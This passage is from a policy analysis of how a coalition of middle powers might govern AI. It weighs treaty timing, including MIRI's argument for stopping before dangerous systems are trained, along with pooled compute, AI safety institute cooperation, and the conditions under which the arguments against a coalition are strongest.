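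The plan leaves difficult questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until governments are ready to approve the treaty, which could mean settling them in the middle of an emergency. MIRI's more basic objection to waiting is that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because they may not be able to recover afterwards. Crisis planning depends on a limited disaster coming first, which nobody can guarantee. But a coalition would lose nothing by drafting a text that its members could apply now and others could adopt after an accident.

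**Pooling AI capacity** would address middle powers' dependence on the superpowers more than the dangers of AI. Brookings proposes that middle powers share large training runs, computing, testing and data, and promise to buy from each other. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where buyers care who controls the system. This would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

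Such a programme would make members less afraid of losing American models, and so more willing to sign a treaty. But it would also create companies and ministries with a reason to oppose strict limits. And because it would need American processors for years, it would be hard to combine with an embargo on the United States.

**Technical cooperation short of a treaty** is the easiest option to start because much of it exists. Government AI safety institutes already run joint tests and have agreements with leading laboratories. Chatham House proposes adding rapid-response teams that could work across borders after an incident. Its *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that governments should build solutions in small groups first and expand them later, because large summits are too crowded to produce agreements. But the institutes' access depends on the companies' consent. A coalition treaty could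 legally require companies to grant access in member countries, but it should leave the existing network separate so that a dispute over the treaty would not end the American institute's participation.

### When the harm arguments are strongest and weakest

The case against a coalition is strongest when the agreement withholds supplies from one superpower more than the other, members have no substitute for American models, and Washington and Beijing are close to a deal of their own. Fixed compute thresholds would strengthen it further. The case is weakest against a treaty that requires testing, incident reports and inspections on members' own territory, has thresholds that are easy to revise, and admits any state that meets its terms. The supply limits carry most of the risk, but they are also the coalition's best means of affecting AI development in the United States and China.
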